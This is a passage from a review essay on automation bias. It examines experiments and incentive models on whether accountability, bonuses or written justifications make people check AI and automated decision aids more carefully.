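| Detailed applicant pages visited, first vacancy | 8.32 | 15.18 | 10.47 |
| Interview transcripts visited, second vacancy | 1.21 | 2.33 | 1.75 |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of five, first vacancy | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of five, second vacancy | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

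The warning increased some measures of checking, but the responsibility text had no significant effect on any of them. Neither led to detectably better choices. Every group chose more than four of the five suitable applicants on average, so there was little room for improvement.

Some of the extra checking was also in the wrong place. On the second vacancy, checking increased significantly only for transcripts of applicants' conversations with a chatbot about their personalities, where none of the planted errors could be found. The warning made people look at more information but did not indicate where the dashboard was likely to fail.

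The responsibility text was weaker than an expected interview. It said that participants would "answer questions", but not who would ask them or that anyone would judge the answers. University experiments usually end with a questionnaire, so participants could easily have assumed that the text meant only that. Someone who expects an interview can imagine being asked why they chose an applicant without the required degree, and they need to have opened the applicant's page to answer well. A legal duty doesn't create that need unless someone is going to ask about it.

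Still, the text was more than a reminder, because it led participants to expect questions about their reasoning. That makes this one of the closest approaches to process accountability in an experiment with an automated aid. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that it may have failed because people perform better when they are responsible for the process but not when they are responsible for the outcome. This explanation fits awkwardly with their own instructions, since they told participants to verify and to expect questions about how they had decided.

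Their other explanation is that participants in experiments expect evaluation anyway, so everyone may have felt somewhat responsible. When asked whether they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible under the law, the responsibility group averaged 3.50 out of 5, and the group with basic instructions averaged 2.64. If those ratings are accurate, people felt more responsible without checking detectably more, which is a problem for the idea that feeling responsible makes people check more. But only the responsibility group had read about the law, so the ratings may partly reflect who remembered the text.

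The experiment was also too small to rule out a useful effect of responsibility. On the first vacancy, the responsibility group visited about two more detailed pages than the group with basic instructions. The margin of error runs from four fewer pages to eight more, which includes the increase of about seven seen in the warning group. The difference between the warning and responsibility groups could be due to chance. We can say that a warning about errors made people look further, but not that it worked better than a sense of responsibility would have.

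### Paying people to be right

Vieider's experiment showed that money can affect people differently from an interview, but offering a bonus is still a useful way to test whether people skip checks because they take more effort than they are worth.

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh effort against the value of a right answer when they decide whether to accept an AI's answer, verify it or do the task alone. More people should engage with the task if verification becomes easier or a right answer becomes more valuable.

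They tested the second part of this with 114 people solving large mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and an AI that was right 80% of the time suggested one. Participants earned one cent per correct maze in one half of the experiment and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions when a correct maze earned 50 cents.

A rough calculation shows how much the bonus changed the value of checking. Someone who always follows the AI gets 80% of the mazes right, while someone who solves every maze correctly gets the other 20% too. Solving a maze instead of accepting the AI's answer is therefore worth an average of 10 cents with the high bonus and a fifth of a cent with the low one. The researchers' other experiments paid $4 for 20 minutes, or 20 cents a minute. At that rate, it is worth spending up to 30 seconds on a maze for the high bonus, but less than one second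 for the low bonus. (Participants didn't know the AI's exact accuracy, though they had practised with it and seen which answers were right.)

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, got a different result with a harder task. Online workers judged whether sentences written by an AI were factually accurate. Some worked unaided, some saw search results and quotations that a second AI had found, and others saw that evidence plus the second AI's reasoning and verdict. Workers in the bonus groups could earn an extra hour's pay if they rated at least six sentences and got at least 80% right.

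The analysis covered sentences on which the second AI had little confidence. Unassisted workers were right 67.3% of the time with no bonus and 68.9% with one, a difference that could easily be chance. The bonus didn't improve assisted workers' overall accuracy either. On the sentences the AI judged wrongly, workers who saw its reasoning and verdict did worse than unassisted workers, even when both groups could earn the bonus.

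| | Mazes | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus | 50 cents per correct answer, compared with one cent | An hour's pay for at least 80% correct, compared with none |
| How often the AI was right | 80% | About 60% |
| How to check it | Trace a path on the screen | Search the web and judge the sources |
| Effect on overreliance | Reduced it | No significant reduction |

The bonus rules may explain part of this. In the maze experiment, every extra correct answer earned money, whereas the fact-checkers earned a bonus only if they reached a threshold well above their average. A worker who gets each sentence right 67% of the time and rates 36 of them, roughly the average in the related experiments without a bonus, has about a 6% chance of getting at least 80% right. Being somewhat more careful would probably earn that worker nothing, so they might reasonably decide not to make the effort.

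But the bonus did slow workers down, so at least some of them seem to have tried harder. Among workers without AI assistance, it also raised accuracy on the sentences that the AI got wrong from 61.4% to 67.1%, though this increase was barely statistically significant. The extra effort seems to have done little to keep workers from being misled when the AI's verdict was already on the screen.

In both experiments, making evidence easier to use seems to have helped more than the bonus. Vasconcelos and colleagues gave half their participants a highlighted path through each maze, which visibly crossed a wall whenever the AI was wrong. The highlighting reduced overreliance more than twice as much as the higher bonus did. Jain and colleagues found that showing workers only search results and quotations, without a bonus, raised their accuracy from 67.3% to 73.3%. Practice may matter too. In a later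 round with more experienced workers from the same pool, unaided accuracy on these sentences was 74.1%, and the search results and quotations no longer made a detectable difference.

### A bonus for asking good questions

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two further experiments with incentives, but neither is a clean test of paying for accuracy. In the first, 192 people each answered four difficult questions about law, medicine or an invented language after discussing them with an AI that had been right on three of the four when asked directly. The researchers told half the participants about a possible £6 bonus, which they could earn only if another AI became at least ten percentage points more accurate when it imitated how they had questioned the first.

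Knowing about the bonus had no significant effect on participants' accuracy or on how much they deferred to the AI. This is hardly surprising, since they couldn't tell whether their questions would earn the bonus, and nobody's did. They also had no outside sources, so they could notice when the AI contradicted itself but couldn't verify its answers.

The second experiment did allow proper research. Freelancers saw an AI's answers to 48 questions, 75% of them correct, and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. The first wave of participants received a fixed fee per question. Halfway through the project, the researchers added a $15 bonus for each correct answer, which applied to the second wave. Among participants who received no extra guidance from the AI, accuracy was 74% in both waves. Among those who also received the AI's suggestions on what to research, it was 72% in the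 first wave and 75% in the second.

The researchers did not assign people to the waves at random, and they changed the instructions as well as the payments, so we can't attribute either result to the money. For example, participants in the first wave could earn $100 for writing up their reasoning, while those in the second were required to write it up. Still, people who spent 20 minutes researching each question did no better than the AI alone. Recchia and colleagues also found that online research made them more confident in the AI's answers, even when those answers were wrong. If checking an answer mostly persuades people that it is right, neither a bonus nor an interview will help much.

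### What defenders of accountability can reply

Mosier and colleagues accept much of the sceptics' evidence but draw a different conclusion. They argue that professional pilots have to internalise accountability, and that an experimenter or employer can't simply impose it. In their view, airlines need a culture that supports accountability for how pilots reach decisions, and need to teach pilots which indicators to check and where to find them.

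The point about training is convincing, but the one about internalising accountability risks being untestable, because defenders of accountability can explain any failure by saying that people hadn't internalised it. A fairer test would use something that reliably makes people feel more accountable, such as regular interviews that actually take place, and measure whether they then check more. Mosier and colleagues also go beyond their evidence when they recommend accountability for decision processes in particular. The students who improved in the 2000 experiment had to justify their accuracy or their overall performance, not their reasoning alone.

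A better reply draws on the time that checking took in the same experiment. Mosier and colleagues report no differences in response times, and they infer that students could verify the aid's advice without taking much longer. Defenders can therefore argue that accountability works when a check is quick and gives a clear answer, as reading a gauge does. They would expect it to do little for someone judging obscure factual claims. If they are right, a benefits office should first put the relevant payslip next to the aid's recommendation, then ask reviewers to justify their decisions.

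Training could also make an interview more effective. Mosier and colleagues cite research in which people who experienced an automation failure during training were less complacent than people who only heard that the automation could fail. A new reviewer who has approved a bad claim on the aid's advice during training would have a clearer idea of what to look for and what a supervisor might ask. The experiments by Skitka and by Kupfer and colleagues didn't combine information about errors with a real interview. An experiment that gave people the training, the interview, both or neither would show whether the interview adds anything once people know how to check.

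Defenders can also discount the failed bonus because it tested pay, not accountability, but then they can't cite the maze experiment as support.

Dharanikota and Ilango's demand-forecasting trial, *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, should provide more direct evidence. They plan to test about 400 people in each of two experiments. In the first, the researchers will tell some participants that they are responsible for the AI's errors and others that a separate team is. The second will separately examine who takes the blame, whether anyone monitors performance and whether users can challenge the AI. The registry entry, last updated in April 2026, gives no results.

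The trial's main measure will be how far people move from their own first forecast towards the AI's. Someone who starts at 100 units, sees the AI predict 140 and settles on 110 has moved a quarter of the way. If people move less when they are responsible for errors, they could be examining the advice more carefully or just be afraid to use it. The trial will also record the accuracy of their final forecasts, which should help show whether their caution was useful.

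## Why accountability for a narrow goal leaves errors uncaught

Some people expect accountability to make workers more careful in general. They think someone who expects a supervisor's questions will concentrate harder and so be more likely to catch the aid's errors, whatever the questions are about. Others think people have only so much care to give, and that accountability mostly shifts it towards whatever the supervisor will judge. An employer can choose whichever target is easiest to measure if accountability raises care in general, but if it only shifts care, the employer also has to consider what people will neglect to meet the target.

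The 2000 flight experiment suggests that accountability for a narrow goal shifts people's care toward that goal and away from other tasks, because the groups accountable for speed or tracking checked the aid less than people who thought nobody was recording them. The experiment doesn't rule out that accountability also makes people somewhat more careful in general. The group accountable for overall performance checked more, although nobody had told them which displays to watch.

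### Where people look

Christopher Wickens and colleagues developed the SEEV model to predict where pilots look, based on four influences whose initials form its name. Salience is how much a display stands out, as a flashing light does. Effort is the work of looking at it, such as turning the head or opening another screen. Expectancy is how often people expect to find something new there, and value is how much that information matters to their tasks. Effort makes people less likely to look at a display, while the other three make them more likely to. In a realistic simulation of an automated Boeing 747 cockpit, Wickens, Sebok and colleagues found that the model's predictions correlated at 0.85 with how pilots divided their attention.

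Telling people what they will have to justify mainly changes the value they place on each display, not how noticeable it is or how much effort it takes to check. In the flight task, the tracking target never stopped moving, so it already had the highest expectancy. Checking the aid's advice took effort because it meant turning to a second monitor. Accountability for tracking therefore added value to the display people already looked at most, whereas accountability for accuracy added value to displays they might otherwise have neglected.

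The speed group could quickly learn from the aid's message that something had happened and which button to press. Checking the second monitor added a step before the response. But Mosier and colleagues report no differences in response times in this experiment, which suggests that the speed group saved little time by skipping checks. People may avoid a check because they expect it to slow them down, even if it hardly does.

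Events that the aid misses are especially easy to overlook. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) extended the model to predict when pilots fail to notice unexpected, inconspicuous events away from the centre of their vision. An unannounced gauge reading is much like such an event. In the 1999 version of the flight task, an event occurred about every 40 seconds, but the aid missed one only about every 11 minutes. A student who had learned to wait for the aid's messages would seldom have found anything by checking the gauges between them.

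### Rewarding the part that can be measured

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, reached a similar conclusion about pay. They begin with the debate over paying teachers based on their students' test scores. Critics expected teachers to spend more time on the basic skills tested and less on curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests didn't measure.

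In Holmstrom and Milgrom's main model, a worker can divide attention among tasks in any way, and how tiring the work is depends only on the total. Workers don't mind working up to a certain point, so someone on a fixed wage still does a fair amount and will divide it as the employer asks. If the employer starts paying for results on one task and can't measure the other, the worker stops doing the unpaid task altogether, because a minute on either is equally tiring but only one earns anything. Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to a builder whose customer can measure whether the work finishes on time but not how careful the builder is with details. If the job is worthless without that care, the customer should pay a fixed price and offer no bonus for punctuality.

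The model fits the 2000 experiment fairly well. The unrecorded group resembles workers on a fixed wage, who do some checking because they have no strong reason to do anything else. The speed and tracking groups did have a strong reason to do something else. But the model's prediction is too extreme if people who checked less still checked sometimes.

A more general version allows for tasks that compete only partly. Let B₁ be the value to the employer of an extra unit of effort on the measured task, and B₂ the value of an extra unit on the unmeasured one. Let k be how much unmeasured effort the worker drops for each extra unit of measured effort. If the employer can measure the first task exactly, the best reward for it is B₁ − k × B₂. Suppose an extra unit of effort is worth 3 to a benefits office when it goes to speed and 5 when it goes to checking. If k is 0.2, the office should pay 2 for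 speed. If k is 0.6, it should pay nothing, even though speed is valuable and easy to measure.

k can also be negative, because some tasks make others easier. A reviewer who opens a payslip to confirm the claimant's income is already looking at the employer's name, and might notice that it doesn't match the application. Rewarding the income check would then produce more of the other check too. A narrow target therefore does most harm when it competes with checking for time or attention, as speed and tracking do.

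The theory is about pay, and Vieider found that money and interviews affect people differently. But the theory assumes only that people want to do well on whatever someone will judge, which is plausible for interviews too. It also suggests two remedies besides rewarding people for checking. An employer can weaken the reward for the competing task, for example by dropping a speed target. The employer can also put the tasks that are easy to measure in one job and the rest in another, so that one clerk sorts letters under a speed target while a colleague reviews benefit claims without one.

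*When Thinking Pays Off* offers some evidence from people labelling images with an AI aid. In one group, participants earned 3p for each correct label, plus a 6p bonus if they had chosen to classify the image themselves. The bonus was available only on images where the AI was less confident. Participants accepted the AI's label without trying the task on 10% of the images with a bonus and 45% of those without. Accuracy rose significantly only on images with a bonus, so the researchers conclude that the bonus directed effort to those images rather than making people try harder throughout.

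The accuracy figures hardly support that conclusion. Compared with a group that had no bonuses, accuracy was 1.3 percentage points higher on the bonus images and 1.0 point higher on the others. The difference in acceptance is more convincing, but some of it would have existed without bonuses, since people with no bonuses also accepted the AI's label more often where the AI was better than humans (73%) than where it was worse (22%).

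### When a check is worth the trouble

A simple calculation shows how the target can change whether a reviewer checks at all. The numbers are invented, and both the penalty and the effort of checking are measured by how much the reviewer wants to avoid them.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| e | Chance that the aid is wrong | 0.06 |
| d | Chance that a check reveals the error | 0.9 |
| q | Chance that someone later traces an uncaught error to the reviewer | 0.5 or 0.2 |
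| L | Penalty for a traced error | 100 |
| c | Cost of checking | 2 |

Under outcome accountability, a check saves the reviewer from a penalty only if the aid is wrong (probability e), the check reveals the error (d), and someone would otherwise have traced it (q). Checking is therefore worthwhile if e × d × q × L > c, where L is the size of the penalty and c is the effort of checking. If the office traces half of all errors, the left side is 2.7, which is more than c, so the reviewer is better off checking. If it traces only a fifth, the left side falls to 1.08, which is less than c, and the reviewer is better off accepting the recommendation unread.

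Under pure speed accountability, nobody penalises errors, so L is zero and checking never pays.

*When Thinking Pays Off* derives nearly the same rule. In its model, a person works independently only if the gain in accuracy, multiplied by what is at stake, outweighs the effort. Here, checking would raise the reviewer's accuracy from 94% to 99.4%, but even a reviewer who knows all these numbers and doesn't overtrust the aid may reasonably decide not to check.

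A more accurate aid makes this problem worse. If the aid becomes right 96% of the time and the office still traces half the errors, the benefit of checking falls from 2.7 to 1.8, which is too little to justify checking. If the aid is wrong less than about 2.2% of the time, checking isn't worthwhile even if the office traces every error. *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who call this the human-AI contracting paradox. They find that an organisation may rationally choose a less reliable AI because it keeps people more engaged.

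Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, proved that more elaborate bonuses don't remove the problem. If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct answers, the payment needed to keep people checking grows at least in proportion to 1/e, where e is the aid's error rate. Other payment rules based only on observed accuracy might be cheaper, but their cost still grows without limit as errors become rarer. This is true even of rules that pay for accuracy on a random sample of tasks, because the aid is right on most of those too.

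The proof assumes that the employer can pay people but can't fine them. An employer that can threaten dismissal has a large penalty available, and the threat costs it nothing until it carries it out. Even so, the penalty in the example would have to rise from about 74 to 444 as the aid's error rate fell from 6% to 1%, and there is a limit to how severely an office can reasonably punish someone for one wrong approval.

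Yin and colleagues propose planting errors, as in the test claims described earlier. If the aid is wrong 1% of the time and the office traces half the errors, checking is worth only 0.45 to the reviewer. That value rises to about 2.2 if one claim in 50 is a test with wrong advice and the office always scores the tests.

Being able to tell where the aid is likely to fail also helps, as the Wharton article points out. Suppose all the aid's errors are in claims from self-employed people, who make up a fifth of claimants. The aid is then wrong on 30% of their claims, and checking one is worth 5.4 even if the office traces only a fifth of errors. The reviewer can reasonably leave the other claims unchecked.

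### The price of a false record

Under process accountability, a reviewer has to show that they checked, which they can do by checking properly or by writing a false record. Suppose a real check takes effort c, a false record takes effort f, and the supervisor exposes a false record with probability a and imposes a penalty K. The reviewer is better off checking if c < f + a × K. With f at 0.5 and K at 10, the right side is 2.5 if the supervisor exposes one false record in five, and 1.5 if the supervisor exposes one in ten. If c is between 1.5 and 2.5, the reviewer is better off checking in the first case and faking the record in the second.

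This condition doesn't include the aid's error rate. The table compares the three kinds of accountability, assuming the office traces half of errors and exposes a fifth of false records. If the figure is above 2, the reviewer checks the aid.

| How often the aid is wrong | Outcome | Speed | Process |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 2.7 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 4% | 1.8 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 1% | 0.45 | 0 | 2.5 |

This seems a real advantage for process accountability as aids improve, but it depends on how the supervisor finds false records. The supervisor could ask the reviewer what the payslip said, or look up whether the reviewer opened it, and either method works whether or not the aid was right. If the supervisor checks a record only after an approval turns out to be wrong, a false record is discovered only when the aid is wrong and someone traces the error. With a 6% error rate, that happens 3% of the time, and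 the right side falls to 0.8. The error rate then matters again, and reviewers benefit from faking records.

The condition also does not depend on d, so it can make people do checks that reveal nothing. And it keeps them checking an aid that is almost never wrong, when the office might prefer them to do something else.

*When Thinking Pays Off* shows how people can meet a process target without doing the work it is meant to encourage. A second group earned a 3p bonus for each image they classified correctly after choosing to work independently. They chose to work independently on 87% of images, but their overall accuracy was slightly lower than that of the group without bonuses (63.2% against 64.3%). They also chose to work independently and then submitted the AI's answer 45% of the time, compared with 17% in the group without bonuses. Some of this must be honest agreement, since people who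 classify more images themselves will match the AI more often. But some participants admitted that when they already agreed with the AI, they chose to work independently just to collect the bonus.

### What the calculation leaves out

The reviewer in the example knows how often the aid fails, but real reviewers have only an impression. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* suggests that people with a heavy workload may stop tracking an aid's performance and rely on their earlier opinion of it. A speed target could then both discourage checks and leave people with an outdated idea of how much they need to check. Attitudes matter as well, since people with more favourable views of AI were less likely to correct its errors in the annotation experiment that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes.

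*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models checking as taking more effort the deeper it goes, because a quick look catches the obvious errors and the rest need independent calculation or expert advice. It also finds that people's behaviour can change abruptly at certain points, as it does in the simple formula. If the office traces 40% of errors, a check is worth 2.16 to a reviewer who spots nine errors in ten and 1.92 to one who spots eight in ten. Under the formula, the first reviewer always checks and the second never does, though they are almost equally skilled. Real people are unlikely to be so consistent, but a small change in workload could still have a large effect on how often they check.

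The formula also leaves out conscience and habit. It implies that people who face no penalty never check, yet the unrecorded group in 2000 did some checking. It doesn't cover underreliance either. A large enough penalty for wrong approvals might make a reviewer reject good claims without reading them, which is quicker than checking and just as safe for the reviewer. Raising the stakes also doesn't guarantee better decisions. Jain and colleagues offered fact-checkers a bonus, and their overall accuracy did not improve.

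### Accuracy and process targets can be narrow too

Speed is a narrow goal, but accuracy can be too if the supervisor counts only some decisions. Suppose an aid flags 50 claims out of 1,000 as possible fraud, and a reviewer is accountable only for deciding those 50 correctly. If another 20 fraudulent claims are among the 950 that the aid didn't flag, the reviewer can have a perfect record while the office pays all 20. A process target has the same gap if it only requires the reviewer to verify each flag.

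Holding the reviewer accountable for missed claims as well may not be enough. About 2% of the unflagged claims are fraudulent, so with the same penalty and cost as before, opening one is worth at most 1.9 to the reviewer, even if the office eventually traces every fraud. A rational reviewer would still leave the unflagged claims closed.

The accuracy group's target in the 2000 experiment covered events that the aid missed as well as the aid's messages. But it didn't include tracking, so we might expect this group to have steered a little worse.

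An experiment on prescribing shows how an aid can draw attention away from the error that matters. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017), 120 senior medical students entered prescriptions for nine imaginary patients. Each patient's list included one medicine that was dangerous for them. Some cases had no alerts, and some had an alert on the dangerous medicine. In the rest, the system missed the dangerous medicine and falsely flagged a safe one. The students knew that alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check them in a drug reference, which they could open from the prescribing screen.

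| Share of cases | No alerts | Correct alert | Faulty alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student missed the dangerous medicine | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Student left out the safe medicine | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

The students didn't expect to have to justify their decisions, so the study didn't test accountability. But it shows that a rule to verify every alert could leave errors uncaught. In the cases with faulty alerts, a student who followed that rule perfectly would have prescribed the safe medicine correctly but could still have prescribed the dangerous one every time.

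The experiment also complicates the explanation based on limited attention. Many researchers have thought that automation bias occurs only when people have several tasks at once, as in the flight task. These students had one task and as much time as they liked to resume it after an interruption, and they still relied heavily on the alerts. Automation bias did not change detectably when they were interrupted with a dose calculation, or when they were given longer cases, with eight medicines and 17 pieces of information instead of three and six.

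But the longer cases may not have been much harder. Without alerts, students missed the dangerous medicine in 48% of the long cases and 46% of the short ones. Lyell and colleagues contrast their result with an experiment by Bailey and Scerbo, in which people monitored a system less well when the task was more complex. The easier version had gauges with the danger zones marked, and the harder one showed raw numbers whose limits people had to remember. That may have made each check harder, whereas the long prescribing cases mainly added things to check. Rosbach and colleagues consider the evidence on such factors inconclusive, and suggest that the difficulty of verifying an aid's output may contribute to automation bias.

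If so, removing a competing task won't always get people to look. In SEEV terms, people can still neglect a display because it takes effort to consult and seldom shows anything new. The office with the fraud aid could address this by giving the reviewer ten randomly chosen unflagged claims each week and holding the reviewer accountable for those too. This would catch only a few of the frauds that the aid misses. But if the fraud rate among unflagged claims stayed the same, the reviewer would find about ten frauds a year, enough for the office to estimate roughly how many fraudulent claims it was paying.

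## Whether process rules reward checking the aid or following it

A benefits office that judges its reviewers on how they reach decisions first has to decide what a good process is. It might want reviewers to compare the aid's recommendation with the payslips, or it might have bought the aid so they could stop doing that. Supporters of process accountability usually assume that a good process includes checking. Critics reply that reviewers will do whatever they think the office wants, which may be to accept the recommendation.

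### When people know what their judge wants

Most experiments on process accountability leave participants to guess which methods their judge considers good. As Patil and colleagues point out, people who have to guess tend to choose a method that almost anyone would accept. (People in outcome groups more often know the standard. An experimenter may tell them, for example, that a statistical model's predictions will serve as the benchmark.)

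Employees usually know the approved procedure from written rules, training and colleagues, and eventually follow it without thinking. Whether or not the procedure is any good, it is the easiest one to defend, and following it protects them if a decision turns out badly. If the procedure is to accept the aid's recommendation unless something looks wrong, a reviewer can more easily defend approving a recommendation without reading it than making an unusual refusal.

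Studies without an automated aid support part of this argument. In the 1989 experiment on political opinions, people who knew their audience's views shifted their own towards them. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023), in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, cite a similar finding from auditing by Wilks (2002). Subordinates assessing whether a company could stay in business offered evidence closer to their supervisor's view once they knew it.

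However, conformity can also lead people to check. If the approved procedure is to open the payslips, people who only want to comply will open them. The argument therefore gives more reason to examine what the rule requires than to object to process accountability. Even a good rule can go out of date. If an update to the aid fixes its mistakes about payslips but introduces new ones about rent, reviewers who are just following the procedure will keep opening the payslips.

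Patil and colleagues hypothesise that employers can limit this kind of conformity by making people feel competent, free to use their own judgement and able to affect results. In the benefits office, this might mean letting reviewers change the list of documents to check when they notice a new fault.

Keeping the standard secret doesn't solve the problem either. Patil and colleagues cite a 2006 study in which pressure to justify procedures made people more prone to the decoy effect, where adding a worse option makes a similar but better one look more attractive. One plausible reason is that the worse option gives people an easy way to defend their choice, just as an aid does when it explains its recommendation.

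### Three rules for the same claim

Suppose the income limit for a benefit is £1,200 a month. A claimant writes £1,100 on the application form, but the payslips show £1,350. The aid reads only the form and recommends approval, explaining that "declared income is below the limit". The office could judge its reviewers by any of these rules:

- Use the tool.
- Give reasons for your decision.
- Record what independent evidence you consulted before accepting the recommendation.

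The table shows how five reviewers would fare if a supervisor applied each rule literally and took "use the tool" to mean following it.

| What the reviewer does | Use the tool | Give reasons | Record evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves without opening the file and writes nothing | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Approves without opening the file and writes "declared income is below the limit" | Pass | Pass | Fail |
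| Records £1,350 from the payslips, but approves because "the aid may have newer information" | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Refuses because the payslips show £1,350 | Fail | Pass | Not covered |
| Refuses without opening the file and writes nothing | Fail | Fail | Not covered |

If "Use the tool" means following its recommendation, the rule penalises the only reviewer who got the claim right for the right reason. The rule could instead mean only that reviewers must look at the recommendation, but the office would have to tell them so, and its supervisors would have to treat a well-founded rejection of the recommendation as good work.

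A reviewer can satisfy a rule to "give reasons" just by repeating the aid's explanation. That explanation is true, relevant and what a careful reviewer might write about an honest claim, so a supervisor who doesn't open the file can't tell whether the reviewer checked the claim.

This reviewer fails the rule about evidence if the office defines "independent" to exclude the application form, which is where the aid got its figure. But a reviewer who saw the contradiction and followed the aid anyway would still satisfy the rule. To catch this strong form of automation bias, the office would need to ask reviewers what the evidence showed and how they resolved any conflict with the recommendation. It would also have to audit some of the records, since false ones are easy to write.

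Because the evidence rule applies only to accepted claims, a reviewer could avoid the work by refusing every claim unread. When people instead have to explain themselves only if they overrule the aid, accepting its advice is the easy choice. An office that wants reviewers to check should require the same record for both decisions.

*Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) describes a severe case of a system that favours acceptance. During the Iraq war, operators of the US Army's Patriot missile system had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, and the system shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people. Confusing displays and poor training also contributed. Cummings also argues that people may feel less accountable when they see a computer interface as a legitimate authority. A rule requiring them to use the tool could strengthen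 that impression.

### Making people write down their reasons

In *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026), some students had to give a written reason for each decision about an AI's advice. Each student first drafted a short proposal for analysing educational data, and a language model then suggested eight revisions. The researchers had instructed the model to make four sound suggestions and four flawed ones, including one that cited a made-up or misapplied theory with fictitious references. In the main comparison, 65 students only had to accept or reject each suggestion, and 64 also had to write a brief reason each time.

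| | No reason required | Reason required |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |
| Median time taken by the other students | 121 seconds | 297 seconds |

The increase in accepted sound suggestions could be due to chance, as could the fall in students who accepted everything. The fall in accepted flawed suggestions is much more convincing, and it occurred for all four kinds of flaw. The average student made about 5.8 right decisions out of eight when reasons were compulsory, compared with 4.6 otherwise. Students rejected more bad advice without rejecting more good advice, so having to give reasons didn't just make them more reluctant to use the AI.

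But writing reasons added roughly 22 seconds per suggestion, and half of the suggestions were bad, far more than most people would tolerate in an aid at work. If only 6% were bad and the requirement had the same effect on how often people accepted them, it would prevent about 1.4 errors per 100 suggestions. Each error prevented would take about 25 minutes of extra work, which would be worthwhile for a wrong benefit decision but not for a clumsy sentence.

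The written reasons also show that a "give reasons" rule can require little checking. Students who accepted flawed suggestions most often wrote vague approval such as "worth adding". Others repeated the AI's own argument, especially when it recommended putting the main hypothesis after a long background section, which is the wrong structure for such a proposal. The AI had said this would improve flow and readability, and students gave those benefits as their reasons.

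Even students who rejected bad advice often hadn't checked it. Only 14 of those who rejected the suggestion with the fictitious references mentioned a factual problem. Another 18 objected only that the theory contradicted their hypothesis or was unrelated to it. They would presumably have accepted a fictitious theory that supported their hypothesis. A rule requiring students to look up the references would have addressed this problem more directly, but the experiment did not test one.

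Tao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of giving reasons from the effects of spending more time or of the hint that some suggestions deserve doubt. The students also may not have been accountable at all, since the exercise was anonymous and ungraded and they had little reason to expect anyone to judge their reasons. Having to write down a reason may have helped even without anyone to judge it. If so, the result supports written justification but provides little evidence about accountability.

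The result contrasts with the personnel experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, where telling people they would answer questions later had no detectable effect on checking. Perhaps people check more only if they have to explain each decision as they make it. The tasks were too different for us to be sure, and the personnel experiment could have missed a useful effect.

The experiment also doesn't test the argument about conformity, because the instructors hadn't told students how to judge the suggestions and the exercise lasted a single session. Reviewers who write reasons every day will learn which phrases satisfy their supervisor. Some students had already started to save effort with a stock phrase, writing "Not really necessary" about every flawed suggestion.

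Some employers or teachers may try to prevent this by requiring longer entries. Tao and colleagues cite a report that instructors in Australia require a "decision log" with 50 to 75 words about each AI output. A minimum length rules out an entry as short as "worth adding", but anyone can meet it by paraphrasing the AI's explanation. A short entry such as "payslip for May: £1,350" would be easier to write and audit.

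### Why scrutiny can make an aid more attractive

People who expect scrutiny may rely on an aid more because it seems easy to defend. Aghazadeh and colleagues asked 410 online participants to imagine owning a house and estimate its value. Some needed the figure to decide whether to sell. Others would report it on a business loan application, where a lender might question it. Participants then saw advice from either an algorithm or a human estate agent, always 6% below their first estimate, and could revise their estimate.

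Like the demand-forecasting trial, this experiment measured how far people moved towards the advice, on a scale from 0 to 1. When people received no information about the algorithm's accuracy, those deciding whether to sell moved 0.53 of the way towards its advice, while those reporting to a lender moved 0.72. Someone who started at $300,000 and received advice of $282,000 would end up at about $290,500 in the first case and $287,000 in the second.

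The algorithm itself seems to have been more attractive to people who expected scrutiny. If they were simply more cautious about overstating a value on a loan application, they should also have moved further towards the human agent's equally low figure. But without information about the agent's accuracy, participants moved 0.58 of the way towards it when reporting and, judging from the published averages, about 0.57 when deciding whether to sell.

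Aghazadeh and colleagues hadn't predicted this result, so they ran a second experiment to explain it. All 101 participants were preparing a loan application, and the researchers told them to aim for either an objective estimate or an accurate one. When the aim was objectivity, 54% chose the algorithm over the human agent, compared with 37% when the aim was accuracy. This difference fell just short of statistical significance, but a measure that included the strength of people's preferences was significant. People also thought the human was more prone to bias and the algorithm more prone to error. Someone who expects to be accused of bias could therefore prefer the algorithm while believing it makes more mistakes.

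These experiments are limited evidence about process rules. The loan applicants reported feeling only slightly more pressure to justify using the advice, at 3.82 out of 7 against 3.44. The researchers also planted no error for people to catch, so moving towards the algorithm wasn't necessarily overreliance. And the effect depended on what people knew about the algorithm. The gap was much smaller when the researchers said that 90% of its estimates were accurate, with people moving 0.70 of the way when reporting and 0.65 when deciding whether to sell.

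Workers may also worry about being blamed for disagreeing with an aid. Some participants in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* feared legal consequences if they departed from an AI's medical recommendation, especially if the recommendation stayed in the patient's record. Keeping a record to encourage checking could therefore lead people to agree with the aid instead.

Fears of blame may be exaggerated. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy ran two survey experiments about judges who used an algorithm, with representative samples of Americans. They found no support for the effects on blame they had expected, whether or not the judge agreed with the algorithm. But the public doesn't decide whether to discipline a reviewer, and people act on the blame they expect, even if they overestimate it.

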